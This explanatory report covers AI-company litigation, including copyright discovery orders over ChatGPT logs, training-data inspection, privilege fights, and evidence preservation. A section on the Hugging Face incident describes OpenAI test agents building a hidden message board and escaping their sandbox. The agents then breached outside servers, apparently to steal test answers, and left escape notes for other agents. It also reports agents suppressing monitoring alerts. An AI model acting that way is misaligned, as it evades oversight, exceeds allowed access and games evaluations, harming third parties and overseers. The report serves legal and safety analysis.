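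Two other disputes, over the review of models before release and the resources for safety research, became public mainly through former insiders and journalists. Helen Toner, another of the directors who fired Altman, said in 2024 that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, described an example in 2025. Altman had reportedly told Murati that the legal department saw no need for GPT-4 Turbo to go before the safety board that OpenAI ran with Microsoft. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who could not understand how Altman had got that impression. Bret Taylor, who became the board's chair after the firing, answered Toner by pointing to WilmerHale's conclusion.

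OpenAI had promised a team that Jan Leike helped lead a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by that point. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote on social media that the team had struggled to get enough computing power. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had more to do.

The three-week trial in Oakland settled none of this. On May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding (Michigan Public, 2026). *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated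 its nonprofit structure. They also made no finding about Altman's honesty with the board. Musk vowed to appeal.

Although Musk lost, other plaintiffs are using the records his lawyers obtained. One is Brockman's private journal. In a 2017 entry, he worried that it would be "a lie" to say the founders were committed to the nonprofit if they then changed its form within months. OpenAI said Musk's lawyers had quoted the journal out of context. In March 2026, the judge handling discovery in the copyright cases ordered OpenAI to give parts of it to the newspapers and authors suing the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). MLex (2026) reported that in May she added the depositions that Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had given in Musk's case. She reasoned that the transcripts were relevant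 to OpenAI's commercial plans and could reveal contradictions in the witnesses' later testimony.

### The order to keep every chat

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Its case is now part of a multidistrict proceeding in New York that includes suits by other publishers and authors. OpenAI's main defense is fair use, the rule that allows people to use copyrighted work without permission for certain purposes. According to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), the publishers were asserting rights in 10.8 million works in November 2026 and waiting for a ruling on fair use.

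The publishers want to know how much of their work OpenAI used in training and how often ChatGPT reproduces it, which both sides call regurgitation. Stored conversations would help answer the second question, but OpenAI keeps them in searchable tables for only about 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage.

On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had chosen to erase. Her order, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), noted that OpenAI had still not said whether it would preserve such chats without a court order. According to Law360's *OpenAI*, the company objected that complying would require rebuilding core parts of its data systems and complicate its duties under privacy laws around the world. The duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025.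 OpenAI's *Response to NYT data demands* (2025) says that the company still stores a limited set of chats from April to September 2025, which only a small, audited legal and security team can open.

The parties dispute how fully OpenAI obeyed the order. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026), who include the Times and the Daily News, allege that the company deleted billions of conversations after the first lawsuit and kept deleting them after the order. They also allege that it destroyed nearly all records of output from its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. Much of the evidence they cite is blacked out in the public version, but the motion quotes Judge Wang as saying at a February 2026 hearing that there was "an ongoing issue about how and whether" OpenAI had complied.

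OpenAI told the judge that August that the motion rested on routine discovery practices and a mischaracterization of events, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). The company has similarly accused the Times of deleting evidence of how much its staff had used OpenAI's models.

### Twenty million conversations, then 88 million more

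According to OpenAI, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The news plaintiffs later asked for a sample of 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024, and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then declined to hand over the whole sample and proposed instead to search it and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work.

In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. She reasoned that even those with no trace of the plaintiffs' articles could matter to OpenAI's fair use defense, presumably because they show what people ordinarily use ChatGPT for. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards that satisfied her on privacy: the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of stored conversations, OpenAI would first remove identifying details,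 and a protective order governed who could see the conversations.

OpenAI (2025) asked District Judge Sidney Stein to intervene, arguing that disclosure on this scale could not be proportional to the needs of the case. Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. OpenAI had relied on a decision about secret wiretaps, but he found the comparison weak because ChatGPT users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

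Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objected that nobody had asked or notified the users. It also doubted that anonymizing the chats would protect them. That objection is harder to answer, because people often describe their health, work and family in enough detail that removing their names may not hide who they are. Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, partly blamed OpenAI for collecting and keeping so much data.

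Anthropic had faced such a request before OpenAI did, in a suit by the music publisher Concord, and had offered five million pairs of prompts and answers without filtering them for relevance. OpenAI (2025) pointed out in a letter to the court that the judge in that case never had to decide whether the law required Anthropic to do so.

OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions made with an AI tool. Judge Wang estimated this at over a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI produced a cleaner version on January 22, 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering facts. It says its access controls are meant to stop the plaintiffs from copying or printing conversations that aren't directly relevant. Unlike the Tumbler Ridge logs, these chats remain under a protective order.

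The sample may also be less representative than the plaintiffs expected. They say OpenAI deleted and replaced more than a million conversations after they had selected them, and replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The motion rounds the total up to a tenth of the sample.

In March 2026 Judge Wang added two more sets, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, and told the parties to agree on how to remove identifying details. OpenAI had gathered both sets before it introduced a filter to block regurgitation, so they could show how ChatGPT behaved without the filter. In May OpenAI said that the larger set had been on a computer open to the plaintiffs' inspection since April 2025, which would mean their experts had access to it for a year without recognizing it. The plaintiffs called OpenAI's claim nonsensical, since the company had spent months opposing the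 set's production.

### Reading the training data in a locked room

The judge let the plaintiffs inspect OpenAI's training data but not take it away. OpenAI set up what the court called a sandbox, a tightly controlled room in San Francisco where the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts worked on laptops the company supplied. Toyota had shown its throttle code under similar conditions.

The plaintiffs say they had to fly across the country for days of work at a time, and that in the first week they had nearly a dozen disruptions, including searches that OpenAI shut down while they were running. In November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one machine. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI says the Times had asked for a change to the machine's settings, which wiped the folder structure of a temporary drive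 that the Times's experts were wrongly using for storage. OpenAI says no data was lost and the Times only had to run its searches again.

A sandbox lets outsiders test claims about the data while protecting trade secrets, but it is slow, and the company controls the equipment and software.

### Project Giraffe

OpenAI offered the sandbox after telling the court in September 2024 that it had no tools for searching its training data efficiently. In May 2025 one of its engineers, Vincent Monaco, swore that the company had no mechanism for searching a large set of stored chats for specific content. The plaintiffs now say both statements were false, citing an internal effort called Project Giraffe. News reports in 2026 described it as a tool that searched users' conversations.

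Judge Wang's *Opinion & Order* (2026), dated April 7, confirms that the project existed. It describes a long-running project connected with limiting regurgitation. The project had source code, meeting notes and participants from the legal department. The order mentions tests of a filter but does not say that anyone searched users' chats. The claim that someone did comes from the July motion, which describes Monaco's testimony on April 8.

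According to the motion, Monaco admitted that OpenAI had tools to search its training data for the Times's articles, strip identifying details from chats, and run tests on large collections of them. He reportedly said OpenAI had assembled the set of 78 million by June 2023, six months before the Times sued. The public version blacks out most of his words, so readers have only the plaintiffs' summary of his testimony. OpenAI had told the court in February 2025 that the Giraffe tool the plaintiffs had identified did not work in a way that matched their request. It later said that the project's analysis addressed a different but closely related question. A tool built to test a filter might not be able to search every stored chat for any given article, which would make OpenAI's statements less misleading than the plaintiffs claim. But the plaintiffs also object that none of Monaco's five sworn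 declarations to the court mentioned the search abilities he later described.

The plaintiffs learned this much through Rule 30(b)(6), which lets a party name topics and require a company to supply a witness to speak for it on them. The company must prepare the witness with the information it can reasonably obtain, and the witness's answers bind the company. The rule is useful against AI developers because knowledge of one system may be spread over many teams.

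The method nearly failed when OpenAI chose Monaco, who prepared for two to five hours and spoke only to lawyers. At his first deposition, in January 2026, he said "don't know" more than 40 times, and OpenAI's lawyers objected more than 200 times. When asked whether he and three named colleagues had done most of the project's work, he paused for 18 seconds and said he couldn't tell. Judge Wang found that he was unprepared and that the objections had frustrated the questioning. She put off any decision on sanctions until he had testified again for three and a half hours.

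### What lawyers wrote about pirated books

The book authors suing in the New York proceeding are instead seeking records about why OpenAI deleted books it had downloaded from Library Genesis, an online collection of pirated works. OpenAI deleted the data in 2022. It first told the court that it had done so because it was not using the books, and later said that all its reasons were privileged. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered it to hand over internal messages with its lawyers about the deletion. She held that a company cannot rely on its good faith and then withhold communications that could show whether it acted in good faith. OpenAI said it would appeal. As of July 2026 the authors were planning a motion for spoliation, or destruction of evidence, over the deleted data.

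Writers including Richard Kadrey made similar claims against Meta in California and obtained messages in which its staff expressed doubts. One engineer wrote in 2023 that "torrenting from a corporate laptop doesn't feel right". Torrenting is downloading through a network whose users also upload pieces of the file to each other. According to a memo, the AI team had approval to use Library Genesis after the question went up to "MZ", apparently Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Zuckerberg testified that he had not really heard of Library Genesis.

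Meta tried to keep parts of this material sealed, but Judge Vince Chhabria refused in January 2025, writing that the request aimed to avoid negative publicity, not to protect business secrets. He still ruled for Meta on fair use in June 2025, largely because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. He left open the claim that Meta had distributed pirated copies while torrenting, so discovery on it continued.

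That September, the authors asked for the blacked-out parts of an internal Meta document. They argued that the crime-fraud exception applied because Meta had knowingly distributed more than 40 terabytes of pirated material. The Northern District of California's *Discovery Order* (2025) denied the request after Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson read the document privately. The exception applies only if the crime or fraud was planned or under way when the client sought the advice. The document was dated June 27, 2024, after the downloads in question had ended, and the authors did not contend that any wrongdoing was continuing.

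The timing rule also matters in cases that aren't about books. If a company consults lawyers about an accident after it has happened, the exception will rarely make those conversations discoverable, however bad the accident was. The exception is more likely to apply to advice given while the company is deciding whether to ship a product it knows is dangerous, if that decision amounts to misconduct the exception covers.

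The authors did win one smaller point. Some of the blacked-out entries came from an employee who was not a lawyer and had changed an item's status to "LEGAL_REVIEW". Judge Hixson found that the employee was carrying out a compliance policy and that the entries neither asked for legal advice nor contained any, so Meta had to uncover them. By the same reasoning, a safety team could not make its test results privileged by sending them through a process with a legal label.

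### Evidence that may disappear

OpenAI also faces a trade-secret suit from Apple, which accuses it of using former Apple employees to obtain secret information. In 2026 a federal judge in California called Apple's concerns about preserving some of the evidence "well-taken" and ordered OpenAI to produce certain documents on a faster schedule, according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. The copyright plaintiffs asked OpenAI in January 2024 to preserve chats but did not get a court order until 16 months later. An injured family could ask for the same treatment as Apple if it can show early that specific records are at risk.

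### The records still out of reach

The copyright orders weaken the argument that an AI company's records are too numerous or too private to produce. Judges dealt with both problems by sampling, removing names, limiting access and, for training data, allowing inspection on the company's premises. The parties in a suit over chatbots and suicide could use the same methods to measure how often a model discouraged users from seeking help, and would probably need far fewer than 108 million chats.

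None of the orders in these cases required a company to hand over a model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine how it behaves, or to let opponents run experiments on an unreleased model. None covered red-teaming results or tests for dangerous abilities, which had little to do with copyright. Those records are much smaller than a collection of chats, but a company will probably fight harder to keep them secret, by claiming privilege or warning that disclosure would help attackers.

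The Giraffe dispute came closest to a fight over safety tests. The plaintiffs asked Judge Wang to make OpenAI produce the regurgitation tests it had run after the lawsuits began, or at least list them as privileged. She denied the request without prejudice, so they can ask again, but OpenAI did not have to disclose even how many such tests there were. A company that studies its product's failures while defending a lawsuit may therefore be able to keep the results from its opponents.

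## Could lawsuits bring out evidence of an AI system's most severe risks?

Chats and training data reveal little about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. The best evidence on those dangers is in the safety records of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. These companies publish some of that evidence. Most major models come with a report summarizing the company's safety tests, and OpenAI has published accounts of incidents involving its agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves.

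### What the developers have on file

| Record | What companies usually publish | What a lawsuit could add |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or weapons design | Scores and summaries for released models | Raw results, abandoned tests, results for unreleased models |
| Red-team reports | Short descriptions of methods and findings | Full reports and the weaknesses nobody fixed |
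| Logs of agents misbehaving | Selected incidents | Complete logs and incidents never announced |
| Monitoring data | Occasional research findings | Alerts, missed alerts and how staff responded |
| Release decisions | The policy and the final conclusion | Drafts, objections and the names of those who approved |
| Risk reports | A public version, sometimes with passages removed | The missing passages and the evidence behind them |

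The public record has more detail on test scores than on developers' decisions. A message from an employee who wanted to delay a release could matter more in court than another set of scores, as the engineer's memo would in the heater case. In August 2026 the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) ordered OpenAI to provide a list, of a kind no developer publishes, of every employee who had raised a concern about the safety or security of its model testing, along with the related documents.

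### Finding a plaintiff and proving the cause

The most serious obstacle to using lawsuits against severe risks is that a private plaintiff generally needs an injury. If tests show that an unreleased model can design a pathogen but nobody has been hurt, nobody has a tort claim. Federal courts are strict about standing, the right to bring a case. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that an advocacy group could not create standing by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions.

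California's courts are more lenient. Under the state's Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. In 2023 the California Supreme Court ruled that a doctors' association could meet this test by diverting staff time to respond to an insurer's policy, as long as the work served its existing mission and was not preparation for the lawsuit. The state's attorney general does not need to show such a loss.

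Causation is harder to prove when a criminal uses a model than when an agent acts on its own. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung give the example of a thief who uses AI to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, or whose model it was. The companies that built, adapted and hosted the model may also share responsibility. By contrast, an agent's developer may have a log of every command the agent ran.

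### Defenses that can end a case early

Arbitration clauses are a small problem here, because most victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic would never have agreed to the developer's terms. A hacked business might be an exception if it was also the developer's customer.

The First Amendment is a stronger defense when the harm comes from information. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher liable for a mushroom guide after two readers who had relied on it needed liver transplants. A developer could make a similar argument if its model explained how to prepare a toxin. Section 230 is less likely to help, because a model arguably generates its own answers, though courts have not settled the question. Neither defense fits a case in which an AI agent breaks into a server.

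Settlement is a serious obstacle to bringing out evidence when the plaintiff wants money. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) found that when courts did compel companies to disclose evidence, clear flaws in a system often led to a settlement. The worse the evidence looks, the more a company will pay to keep it out of a trial. States and advocacy groups that want a company to change its conduct have less reason to accept secrecy. Minnesota, for example, made the tobacco companies open their files.

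### Secret and dangerous documents

Cen and colleagues describe a circular problem, which they call the "privatization of proof", that can stop a claim before the plaintiff obtains the evidence. The plaintiff can't justify a request for a company's records without knowing something about what is in them, and the company won't hand them over until the plaintiff justifies the request.

Their most detailed evidence concerns TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. Defendants asked to see its source code in 24 proceedings, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21. In a 2015 California case, the court reasoned that published descriptions of the method and existing validation studies were enough. A New Jersey court disagreed in 2021, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven validation studies it was shown. The defendant in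 that case could also cite an audit of a similar program, in which auditors had found an undocumented design choice that was later shown to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The auditors had that program's code only because a judge in an earlier case had ordered its release.

The TrueAllele figures probably overstate the difficulty for people suing AI companies, since criminal defendants usually have weaker discovery rights than civil plaintiffs. The copyright plaintiffs were able to inspect OpenAI's training data under supervision despite trade secrecy. But the New Jersey case is a reason not to accept a developer's own safety evaluation in place of the underlying records.

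Some records are too dangerous to publish. A full report on how a model helped a tester design a pathogen could help an attacker do the same. That risk is a good reason to keep the report from the public, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a few vetted experts under a protective order. Judge Corley took a similar approach to the Tumbler Ridge chats, allowing redactions of weapons advice but refusing to seal everything. Tests involving classified nuclear information are harder to share this way because the government controls who may see them. A judge may also struggle to tell a dangerous passage from an embarrassing one, so an independent expert would need to check what the company wants to hide.

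### Preserving a model for an expert

Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a lawsuit can take several years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and developers often replace a model within a year or two. Fathom, an AI governance organization, sympathizes with the future juror who must decide whether a company chose reasonable safety tests ten years earlier, when the field was new. Evidence may also be lost if a company deletes or alters the model before the case is decided.

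The model itself is easy to keep, since a trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up about two terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. It is much harder to keep everything an expert would need to rerun the model as it was on the day of an incident.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists the other pieces, including the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model), the logs, the records of each tool the agent used, the documents it could look up, and the settings that determined which version answered. *FALC* (2026), a proposed framework for investigating AI systems, adds the code, the original model if the company later modified it, and checkpoints (copies saved during training that can help show when a behavior appeared). An investigator should also compute each file's hash, a short digital fingerprint that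 changes if anyone alters the contents.

The exact text a model was working from when it acted, which may include web pages and messages from other agents, disappears almost at once unless the company records it. A litigation hold issued months later can't bring it back. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore recommend collecting the most short-lived evidence first. An outsider who can only send questions to a public service has a further problem, because the company may change the model without announcing it.

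Even a perfectly preserved model may behave differently on a second run, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose an agent attacks another computer in one run out of a thousand. An expert who reran the task 100 times would have about a 90 percent chance of never seeing the attack, and would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A few clean replays therefore prove little, and the company could more easily afford thousands of runs than an injured person could.

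The expert also needs a similar environment, and the outside systems that an agent attacked will have changed since the incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that, for severe incidents, developers give investigators secure access to the same model version and the software around it. In a lawsuit, the company could host the frozen model for the plaintiff's expert to test, without handing over the weights. Cen and colleagues argue that judges should allow this kind of exchange. A plaintiff who can query the model, read its logs and use enough computing power may be able to prove the same point without a copy.

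### When an agent attacks another company

In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a company whose researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. They thought the company could be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions. Two years later, OpenAI lost control of agents it was testing for their hacking skills, though the damage was much smaller.

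Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarizes an account by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that has sued OpenAI over the incident. The account is based largely on OpenAI's own technical report and an independent one by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The agents were supposed to have no internet access apart from an internal copy of Artifactory, a tool for storing software. They turned the tool into a hidden message board, used a flaw in it to reach the internet by May 26, and took control of the tool a month later. OpenAI took it offline on July 5 and resumed the tests on July 7. On July 10 and 11, agents used leaked credentials and a malicious dataset to get into Hugging Face's servers. LASST puts the number of agents at about 700.

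The agents were apparently trying to steal the answers to the test, according to a letter that the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general sent to Altman. They wrote that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21.

The letter, dated August 3, asked OpenAI to preserve 11 kinds of material, including records of the unreleased model, earlier break-ins and staff complaints about testing. One request concerned press reports that an agent had left notes for other agents on how to escape OpenAI's internal restrictions. The attorneys general warned of spoliation sanctions. After receiving the letter, OpenAI could hardly deny that it foresaw a lawsuit, so its duty to preserve relevant records began then at the latest. The attorneys general, all Republicans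 according to *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (Mack, 2026), also told the company to stop running tests in which models attempt advanced attacks. Those tests were dangerous in this case, but developers also use them to learn what their models can do.

Alabama's subpoena was much more demanding than the letter, with 16 requests under the state's consumer protection law, including one for all materials relating to the unreleased model. If OpenAI no longer has a document, it must say who destroyed it, when and why. *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (CBS News) reports a similar demand from California, and *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports one from Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure a year earlier.

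California sued OpenAI on November 16, according to the Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the company a public nuisance and accuses it of deceiving people about safety. He wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them. Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and he argues that the full extent of the danger remains unknown because the company has not been open about it. OpenAI replied that every major lab faces the same challenge and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

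Hugging Face would be the strongest private plaintiff, because it suffered the intrusion and OpenAI has publicly admitted that its agents were responsible. But Hugging Face has not sued, and it worked with OpenAI on the response. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that there were "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction. Companies that depend on one another may prefer a private arrangement to a lawsuit. If so, the company with the strongest case will often be the least willing to sue.

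LASST has therefore had to rely on its own injury, which is the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing officials and the public about the incident. It accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes one to be accessed. A California law in force since January 2026 bars a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously, but LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. OpenAI could also argue that the new law covers only harm to the plaintiff, and that the agents harmed Hugging Face, not LASST. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

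If the case survives, OpenAI's internal records will be central to establishing what the company knew. LASST could ask who had seen the message board before July, and who decided to resume the tests two days after taking the compromised tool offline. OpenAI's technical report and METR's review came out on August 26, a month before LASST sued, so most of what the public knows so far came from the companies involved, METR and reporters. In discovery, LASST could check those accounts against messages and sworn testimony. The state investigators are more likely to get the records quickly, but they may keep them confidential.

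### When no disaster has happened

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They rely on the Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they challenge five practices, including developing self-improving AI and artificial general intelligence. No defendant had responded when Bot Mutiny published its account the next day.

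The plaintiffs rely heavily on what the companies have said in public. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such statements help show that the companies take the danger seriously. But a judge can't learn from an executive's estimate in an interview what the company's latest tests found or how well its safeguards work.

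The plaintiffs can ask for that evidence early. In California state court, a plaintiff can generally send document requests ten days after serving the lawsuit, and a motion to dismiss does not automatically stop discovery. The companies will almost certainly ask the judge to pause it, and judges handling complex cases often agree. A company could also file a motion under a California law against suits that target protected speech. Filing that motion freezes discovery unless the judge makes an exception, though some public-interest suits are exempt.

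To get past these motions, the nonprofits will need to show that they lost money or property, probably through diverted staff time, as LASST is trying to do. They will also need to explain which law the companies are breaking. The Unfair Competition Law lets plaintiffs sue over practices that violate other laws, as well as practices that are unfair or fraudulent, but no law clearly forbids building a more capable model. California judges can decline to decide cases that would make them act as regulators, and a request to halt the work of five large companies would give them reason to.

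The plaintiffs have a better chance of getting records about harm that agents have already caused. Besides the Hugging Face attack, they cite press reports that AI agents got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and that companies were investigating thousands of similar events. A judge could reject the request to halt development but allow a narrower claim over unauthorized access. The plaintiffs could then seek each company's internal list of incidents, which would show how often agents misbehave and how the companies responded. If the judge dismisses the whole suit, they will probably get no internal records.

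Florida tried something similar in September, when its attorney general asked the judge in the state's existing suit to block OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. Florida faces fewer obstacles because it doesn't have to present staff hours as an injury, but it still has to persuade a court to restrict work that no statute directly prohibits.

### What different liability rules would bring out

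Lawyers disagree about which liability rules should govern AI harms, and the choice affects which records a lawsuit reveals. Records of a company's tests, safeguards and release decisions are directly relevant to a negligence claim, but a plaintiff relying on strict liability may need fewer of them. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts regard AI as socially useful.

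In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defense of negligence liability. He prefers a flexible rule because foundation models, the general-purpose models behind systems like ChatGPT, have so many uses. He especially favors a rule that considers their benefits to people other than the company and its customers. He argues that product liability law poorly fits much of what developers do, including using models inside the company. This matters for severe risks because the most capable models are tested and used internally before any customer gets them.

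Ramakrishnan also wants to make it easier to prove negligence. If a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong for a person, he would let a jury consider negligence without further proof that the developer was careless. Anat Lior of Drexel University similarly told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault without examining the car's data. A rule like this would help plaintiffs who can't get a company's records. It might also let them win without seeking those records, although the company would have a reason to produce them if it wanted to show that it had been careful.

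Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, favors strict liability for advanced AI and a broader use of punitive damages. As van der Merwe and colleagues also point out, a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, so the threat of a later lawsuit does too little to deter it. Weil wants courts to make companies pay for that risk earlier, when a smaller accident shows that they took it. Suppose an AI agent does $1 million of damage, and the jury finds that the company's conduct also carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost is $100 million, and in the simplest version of Weil's proposal the company would pay that amount as punitive damages even if it had not acted maliciously.

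Weil's proposal would give plaintiffs a strong reason to seek tests for dangerous abilities and internal estimates of risk, because the size of the award would depend on them. But courts would have to drop their usual requirement of malice or conscious disregard. The Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages are likely to be constitutional, and the award in this example is 100 times those damages. Courts may consider harm that could have happened but didn't, which helps Weil's case, but judges have usually had in mind harm far more likely than a 1 in 10,000 chance.

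Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one, but they see lawsuits as a useful stopgap and a supplement to later rules. In his own article, their coauthor Ramakrishnan is more worried about the effect on evidence. He argues that fear of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, which society depends on them to find. He therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to make sure that developers investigate. Weil's proposal could make this problem worse. If a company had written down the 1 in 10,000 estimate, the plaintiff would have the number used to calculate the award, but if it had never made an estimate, the plaintiff's experts would have to defend their own.

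## How far can evidence from lawsuits be trusted?

If a lawsuit uncovers an AI developer's safety records, the public will see only a small part of them, and lawyers will have chosen much of that to help their side. A genuine document can therefore give a misleading picture of the company.

### What gets lost on the way to the public

A hazard enters the court record only if it injures someone who can sue, and most suits end before much evidence comes out. According to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*, federal courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to September 2025, and 1,681 of them, or 0.4 percent, reached trial. In 1990, 4.3 percent did.

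Hubbard's *Preservation Costs Survey Final Report* (2014) found that companies collect and review, on average, slightly less than half of the data they preserve for lawsuits. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Litigation Cost Survey of Major Companies* (2010) found that in major cases that went to trial in 2008, companies handed over an average of 4,980,441 pages, and lawyers marked 4,772 of them, about one in a thousand, as exhibits. The exact ratio is uncertain because only about a fifth of the Fortune 200 companies responded, and the business groups behind the survey wanted courts to narrow discovery. Judges may also seal some of the exhibits.

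These filters bias the evidence in opposite directions. Plaintiffs' lawyers pick the most damaging pages, so a company can look worse in court than it would to someone who read all its files. But settlements tend to keep the worst files out of court, so the public may never learn of the most serious cases.

Research based on court documents has both problems. Wieland, Rutkow and colleagues (2014), in *Who Has Used Internal Company Documents for Biomedical and Public Health Research*, found 361 health studies based on companies' internal documents. Ninety percent concerned tobacco companies, whose files the Minnesota settlement had opened, and 97 percent used documents from litigation. Gagnon and Dong (2023), in *What did the scientific literature learn from internal company documents*, reviewed 37 papers on drug companies. The papers covered only a handful of products, but Gagnon and Dong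 argue that the scandals in such documents reflect normal practice in the industry. They may be right, but the files of a few companies sued over a few drugs can't establish what is normal.

### One alarming email

Suppose two companies each hand over 5 million documents. At the careful company, one document in 100,000 is a message that would alarm a jury, compared with ten in 100,000 at the careless one. A complete search would find about 50 such messages at the careful company and about 500 at the careless one.

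A lawyer who wants 20 shocking emails for a trial can find them at either company. Evidence helps to choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other, and a search this large is practically certain to turn up an alarming email in both cases. A juror can therefore learn almost nothing from such an email about which kind of company wrote it.

The rate of alarming messages in a random sample is much more informative. An expert who reads 100,000 documents drawn at random should expect about one alarming message at the careful company and about ten at the careless one. She would find five or more in about 97 percent of such samples from the careless company, but in only 0.4 percent of samples from the careful one. She also needs to know the total number of documents, because a careless company with 500,000 would have about 50 alarming messages, as many as the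 careful company with 5 million.

Real cases are harder to judge. Nobody knows the normal rate of alarming messages, since companies that have not been sued don't release their internal email. A company whose engineers feel free to report dangers may also produce more alarming messages than one whose engineers keep quiet. Meta has complained that its opponents quote its research selectively, and a company that studies its own product has more research for opponents to quote.

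A single message can still prove a specific fact. The invented heater company's memo would show that an engineer had warned her manager about the switch by March 2021, even if it were the only such memo among 5 million documents. It would not show that the company habitually ignored its engineers.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

The table ranks the main kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest as proof that a product is dangerous.

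| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Allegation in a complaint | What the plaintiff hopes to prove | The lawyer may have no proof yet |
| Lawyer's brief | Which documents one side thinks matter | An advocate chose the quotations |
| Internal message | Who knew or feared something, and when | The writer may have been wrong, or joking |
| Jury verdict | Legal responsibility for a particular injury | Jurors give no reasons, and the next jury may disagree |
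| Sworn testimony | Why people acted as they did | Witnesses forget, and some lie |
| Internal study | What the company measured | It may be preliminary or badly designed |
| Independent analysis of raw data | Whether the data support the claimed hazard | One side usually pays the expert |

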